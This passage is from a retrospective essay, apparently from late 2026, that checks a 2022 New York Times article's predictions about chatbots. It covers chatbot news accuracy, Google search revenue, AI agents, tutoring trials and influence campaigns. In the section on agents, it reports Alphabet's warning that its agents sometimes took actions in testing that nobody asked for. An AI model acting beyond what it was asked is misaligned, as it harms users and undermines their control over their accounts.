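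People found the false answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people are wary of machines because they commonly assume machines are mechanical and lack human judgment, and a conversational style weakens that assumption and makes them less wary. The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check, and nearly half of those who had the button clicked it.

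The published summaries give the direction of these effects but not their size, so the effect of style may be small. The result for the optional button is also less certain than the result for style, because people who chose to click it may already have been more doubtful. Still, the icon's message was much the same as Howard's advice and Character.AI's notice, and it wasn't enough.

Practice may not be enough either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake and discussing them with an AI system. They did 21% better with its help. But by the fourth week, their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small and concerns fake news rather than chatbots' own errors, but it doesn't support the idea that people become better judges just by using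 AI.

The people Hagar interviewed already had some distrust of the answers, which they knew were imperfect but used for convenience. CJR adds that they still went to authoritative outlets for high-stakes stories. That habit is sensible and limits the damage from errors, but it doesn't take into account how likely an error is.

### How reliable the answers are

Suzgun and colleagues ran their test from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day they used an AI model to write questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages, 2,100 questions in all, each with five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. The weakest, an older and smaller model called GPT-4o mini, got 69.0%. (Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok means little.)

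Real users don't get five options to choose from. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 70% without them. The best chatbots' accuracy dropped by 11 to 13 percentage points.

They also altered some questions so that each contained a false premise. One was about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe and asked who the six survivors were. The tempting option correctly described a group of nine people in the BBC article, but those were the victims. The right response was to choose "insufficient information". Four chatbots answered 100 such questions each:

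| Chatbot | Ordinary questions right | False-premise questions right | False premises noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better on the altered questions than random guessing, which would have scored about 17%. Claude often identified the question's mistake in its reasoning but still chose a wrong answer. The researchers used only English questions designed to mislead, so the scores don't predict everyday performance, and all four companies' products change quickly. But people do misremember the news, and children's questions often rest on a misunderstanding. On these results, a user who is partly wrong about a story is less likely to be corrected, even though that user needs correction most.

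Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI systems, published much worse figures in May 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of four popular chatbots with 3,136 prompts on politics, health care and other subjects. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

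An answer could count toward that 90% for leaning toward one party or citing a foreign state-controlled outlet, even if every fact in it was right. Nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error, and that is the better figure to compare with the BBC test.

Most of the remaining gap could come from what the two groups counted. Suzgun's team scored one fact per question, while Forum AI looked for any error in a whole answer. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. A chatbot that scores 96% on single facts would then make at least one error in about a third of its answers. This calculation treats errors as independent, which real ones aren't, but much the same chatbot could still produce both figures.

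Chatbots' accuracy also varies by subject. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI found errors in 26% of answers on long-standing topics and 44% of those on breaking news. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. In a study by 22 public broadcasters, including Germany's DW, journalists graded the answers instead. They found major factual errors in 20% of answers and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%.

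The audits also differ on which chatbot is best. In Forum AI's test, ChatGPT was the most accurate, at 91.1%, and Grok the least, at 57.1%, but in the BBC test, Grok 4 was well ahead of GPT-5. This may be partly because Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 almost never did, which would help Grok with questions written from BBC articles. A user could reasonably conclude from both audits that long answers about breaking news need checking, but not that one brand is safe.

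### Whether tools will make chatbots dependable

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, expects many of these errors to become rarer, though Magnus cites a 2022 essay in which he and Sayash Kapoor called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator". *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarizes a talk at Northwestern University in which he argued that chatbots are becoming more reliable because companies now combine language models with tools that search the web, retrieve documents and analyze data. He said his children, who are in elementary school, may never experience hallucinations the way adults do today. He thought people might come to treat chatbots as a "truth oracle" for simple factual questions, though he considered this neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable.

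The BBC test supports him on the value of tools. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, accuracy on the North American questions fell by 31 to 46 points, depending on the chatbot. Over 70% of all errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page, and only 3.3% because it misread the right one. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an even larger gain. Researchers gave models summaries of articles by the fact-checker PolitiFact, and the best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without them.

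But in that experiment, professional fact-checkers had already done the most difficult work. On the open web, a chatbot has to choose its own sources and can choose unreliable ones. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of The Ballot Brief, a one-person website that became a key source for chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms. Its owner meant no harm, but some of the site's errors appeared in those answers. Chua thinks chatbots favored the site because its format suited them, not because it was reliable.

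Narayanan compares chatbots to Wikipedia, which many people once distrusted and now treat as authoritative. Magnus makes the same comparison but points out that Wikipedia also changed its policies to make misinformation harder to insert. Magnus could not see what the chatbot equivalent would be. Web search offers a partial equivalent, since a company can stop its chatbot from using a bad page without retraining the model. But someone has to notice the page, and each company has to act. After the Post raised the problem with The Ballot Brief, ChatGPT cited the site far less, according to Chua, while citations from Anthropic's chatbot increased.

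## What the article expected, and what happened

The article contains four sets of expectations about chatbots, and few of them belong to a named person.

| Expectation | Who held it |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbots would reinvent or even replace search engines | "Many experts", none of them named |
| Siri, online marketing and children's homework would "never be the same" | The line under the headline, which an editor may have written |
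| People would use chatbots to spread falsehoods | Metz, in his own voice, and Jeremy Howard |
| Companies could not control technology already in circulation | Unnamed experts, then Metz in his own voice |

The boldest of these expectations, in the line under the headline, has the least support. Metz writes that chatbots are "poised" to change search and that people "could" use them to spread untruths, but that line has no such hedge. The article then says nothing more about marketing, and on homework it offers only Howard's daughter and a mention of term paper topics. None of the expectations has a date, so the people who held them could always say it was too early to judge, but four years is long enough to see which way each has gone.

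### Google's "code red"

In his December 10 article, Metz wrote only a few sentences about the future of search. On December 21, he and Nico Grant, a Times reporter who covered Google, published an article about it, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (2022). They reported that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red", which they compared to pulling the fire alarm.

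For this article, Grant and Metz obtained a memo and an audio recording of a meeting from inside Google. According to these, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of many groups, and Google had reassigned staff to build AI products before a conference expected in May. In the recording, a manager conceded that smaller companies worried less about releasing such tools, but said Google had to join in or the industry could move on without it. Google planned to release prototypes that fell short of its usual safety standards, perhaps to no more than 500,000 people, with a warning that they might make false or offensive statements.

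Google had the technology already, in LaMDA, and its own researchers had invented the design underlying ChatGPT. Grant and Metz gave two reasons why it might hold back. One was its reputation, since a chatbot that produced falsehoods or hate speech could damage a brand that Google had spent decades building. The other was advertising, which supplied more than 80% of its revenue. Google earns money when people click on ads beside search results. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, argued that people who got a perfect answer to every query would not click on any. (He ran Vectara, the start-up whose test of invented summaries Metz reported a year later, and it was building search technology of its own.)

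Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher whom Metz quoted again in January, didn't expect Google to overhaul Search suddenly. "Google Search is fairly conservative," she said, adding that it tries not to mess up a system that works. Many experts, again unnamed, agreed that Google would keep improving its search engine step by step.

### Search in 2026

Mitchell was right about the first few years. Google did not open AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of search, to all American users until May 2025, almost two and a half years after the "code red". In September 2025, a Google manager posted that AI Mode would become the default, but two days later he said he had not meant that it was replacing ordinary search (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*).

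Together, though, these steps have amounted to a large change. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users. Google had also combined it with AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear with search results, in what he called "one seamless Search experience". The experts who expected chatbots to reinvent search were right, though Google itself did much of the work.

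Chatbots have not replaced Google's search business. When ChatGPT appeared, *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 2022) said $149 billion a year in business was at risk. In the third quarter of 2026, the same part of the company took in $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is about 70% more than an average quarter in 2021. Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

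If Awadallah was right that good answers stop people from clicking on ads, paid clicks should have fallen. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they rose 8% and that the average price per click rose 4%, according to the quarterly filing of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Together these increases account for the growth in revenue, since 1.08 × 1.04 is about 1.12. The click count includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so it doesn't measure search alone.

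But Awadallah was partly right. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in October that searches in AI Mode earn less than ordinary ones, and gave this as one reason search revenue growth had slowed from 17% the quarter before. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) notes that Google did not reveal how much less. Schindler argued that people would not otherwise have made most AI Mode queries, so these add to revenue even at a lower rate. Investors were unconvinced, and the next day Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since the company went public in 2004, though lower profits and heavy spending on AI also worried them.

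ChatGPT has grown from a million users to more than 1.2 billion a week, over 100 million of whom pay, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews that cites Bloomberg. In *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, Schwartz (2026) quotes Adam Fry of OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT handles about one "search-like" query for every five on Google. Fry was speaking to the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz, who predicted in December 2022 that ChatGPT would not replace search, but said that even 5% of Google's market share would be "a huge number".

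Fry's figure should be read with caution. OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, points out that web traffic data give a different result. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). One question to a chatbot may also replace several searches, or none. Google searches are also increasing, so much of ChatGPT's volume is probably new rather than taken from Google.

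### Marketing, assistants and homework

Online marketing has changed less than promised in the line under the headline, at least in where the money goes. Chatbots can carry ads, which Grant and Metz had doubted. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ChatGPT's advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after the company began selling ads, but Google's search business takes in that much in about a day and a half.

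Other websites may have lost more than Google has. The number of ads that Google showed on partner sites and apps fell 14% in the third quarter, and AdSense, which places ads on other people's web pages, shrank. The reason could be that people are reading answers on Google instead of visiting the pages behind them, but the figures alone can't establish the cause. Pichai says AI features in search send billions of clicks to websites every week.

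Metz's comparison with Siri was broadly right but understated what assistants would be able to do. The newest assistants are agents, programs that carry out tasks. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects, often without being asked each time. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to Mark Zuckerberg in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Google also has an agent, Gemini Spark.

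Howard's advice not to believe everything is no longer enough with agents. A user can doubt a false sentence about Mark Twain, but an agent may act on false information, for example by sending an email, before the user can check it. Alphabet warned investors in its October filing that its own agents had sometimes taken actions in testing that nobody had asked for.

Three randomized trials published in 2026 offer better evidence about homework than one father's experience. Their results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

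In Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, equates the students' gain in mathematics with more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most. Google was testing its own product, but it used a randomized trial, which makes the result hard to dismiss.

Students in 18 Tennessee middle schools had access to Khan Academy, a site with lessons and exercises, along with an AI tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence of whether children will turn to one unprompted than of how well one teaches.

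*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. One possible reason is that students let the tutor do work they would have learned from.

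Howard sat with his daughter and told her what to watch for, which is closer to the teacher-led classes in Sierra Leone than to the other two trials. The three trials also differ in age group, country and product, so supervision may not explain their different results. None measured how many students hand in a chatbot's work as their own, which is probably what most parents feared when they read that homework would never be the same.

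### Propaganda, and whether it persuades

The line under the headline refers to a "misinformation problem", a phrase that covers both accidental and deliberate falsehoods. A child who repeats a chatbot's mistake in a school report spreads misinformation in good faith. Howard warned about disinformation, which is spread on purpose. He imagined someone programming "millions of these bots" to pose as people and persuade others of a point of view through conversation.

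On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Neither looked much like Howard's army of bots, as The Record describes them in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research center in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The Iranian operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, the tactic closest to what Howard had described, but the comments appear to have drawn little attention.

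Howard was right that people would use chatbots for propaganda. ChatGPT saved the operators labor on the writing, but the difficult part was getting people to notice it. They relied on older methods to do that, such as a respectable-looking institute or a byline in a real publication.

Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. That is evidence that the claims reached people, but not that they changed minds, since officials may deny a story that hardly anyone believes. Talking with a chatbot may persuade people, though. In the month-long experiment on fake news described earlier, people judged items more accurately while an AI system discussed them. But those people had agreed to talk to the system, and it was there to help them, whereas a stranger's bot first has to get someone to talk to it.

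OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it catches on its own service, so its report would not include any that hid their accounts well or ran on another company's model. Howard's millions of bots may exist, but these two cases are not evidence of them.

### Technology already in circulation

Metz's claim that companies could not contain the technology has held up well. He based it on the free circulation of ideas, papers and code. Companies now also publish many models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own hardware. Some of Google's Gemma models are small enough for a personal device, and people had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times by July 2026, according to Pichai. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) describes a far larger model from a French company.

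Meta could switch off the public demo of Galactica, and OpenAI could ban the Russian and Iranian accounts. Neither remedy works on a model that someone has already downloaded. The developer can't see what the user asks the model to write and can't take back the copy.

"Cannot control" is still too broad for the strongest systems, which companies keep on their own computers. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026. It completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). That gap matters to programmers but much less to propagandists, who need only the fluent prose that ChatGPT could already write in 2022. Metz's argument therefore did not depend on open models catching up, at least for the misuse he had in mind.

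### What other reporters had already written

Metz's expectations were common by December 10. Five days earlier, Carpenter had asked in Fortune whether Google should be worried. Carpenter quoted Aaron Levie, an executive Metz also quoted, who compared ChatGPT with the arrival of Google and the iPhone. Carpenter also quoted a TechCrunch editor, who wrote that such a system supplanting Google "isn't a new idea" but that ChatGPT should have Google scared.

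Carpenter was more cautious than Metz's unnamed experts. He thought talk of replacing Google was premature, because chatbots still gave wrong and sometimes dangerous answers, while Google let users judge the links for themselves. He also expected Alphabet's money and language-model research to give it time to respond. His forecast for the next four years was better than the experts' claim that chatbots could "reinvent or even replace" Google.

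The warning about confident errors was not new either. On December 9, also in Fortune, Mollman (2022) wrote in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week* that ChatGPT was "sometimes flat-out wrong while sounding completely confident". He had asked it about Bakugan, a toy his son wanted, and preferred its one-paragraph answer to Google's page of ads and links. He advised readers to treat ChatGPT with caution, as they would Wikipedia.

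Two days before Metz's article, the Times ran a broader piece, *A Smarter Robot* (Lopez, 2022), in its morning newsletter. *A Smarter Robot* mentioned that ChatGPT had wrongly told a user that Chad was the only country whose name starts and ends with the same letter. It also discussed jobs and the possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

Metz was therefore not the first to anticipate the boom. His article did more to help readers understand the errors, because it included Margolis's test on two rival systems, a name for the problem and at least part of an explanation. It also discussed what would happen once the technology spread beyond the companies that made it, a subject the two Fortune articles hardly touched.

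### What the article left out

Several subjects that dominate the debate about AI in 2026 are missing from the article or mentioned only in passing. Some were already apparent at the time.

Copyright is the clearest case, because Metz had just written about it. His article *Lawsuit Takes Aim at the Way A.I. Is Built*, published on November 23, 2022, reported that the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick was suing Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that learned to write code from other programmers' work. Seventeen days later, Metz wrote that ChatGPT had learned from "a sea of digital text" but did not ask whose text it was.

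Metz's own newspaper covered job losses and catastrophic risk that week. Lopez warned that automation on this scale could take people's jobs, and cited a survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, on the danger of accidentally training AI systems to pursue goals that conflict with people's. Metz didn't have to cover these risks in an article about trust, but a reader who saw only his piece would have thought that the worst outcome was a flood of propaganda.

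Emotional dependence on chatbots was foreseeable from facts Metz reported. A Google engineer had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, and Margolis said LaMDA kept him entertained. If a chatbot could convince someone who worked on it that it had feelings, lonely users were likely to become attached to one. Metz used the engineer's belief only to show how LaMDA had "captured the public's imagination."

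A reporter could have predicted that programmers would use chatbots heavily, since Howard's daughter got working code from one and Lopez noted that ChatGPT could automate tasks that take people hours. Coding agents would have been harder to predict. They work through a long task on their own, running the program and fixing what fails. Pichai says a team working on Google's Chrome browser is on track to finish a two-year job in three months using agents.

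The scale of investment was even harder to predict, and no reporter could reasonably have done so in 2022. There were hints that AI would be expensive. Carpenter quoted Sam Altman calling ChatGPT's running costs "eye-watering" and put OpenAI's funding to date at about $2 billion. But Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and has committed to $924.4 billion of future purchases.

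Research done by AI was probably the least foreseeable development. Lopez's most advanced example was Consensus, a program that found and summarized scientific papers. The chatbots Metz wrote about sometimes failed at simple arithmetic, and nothing in their answers suggested that within four years their successors would prove theorems that generations of mathematicians had been unable to prove.
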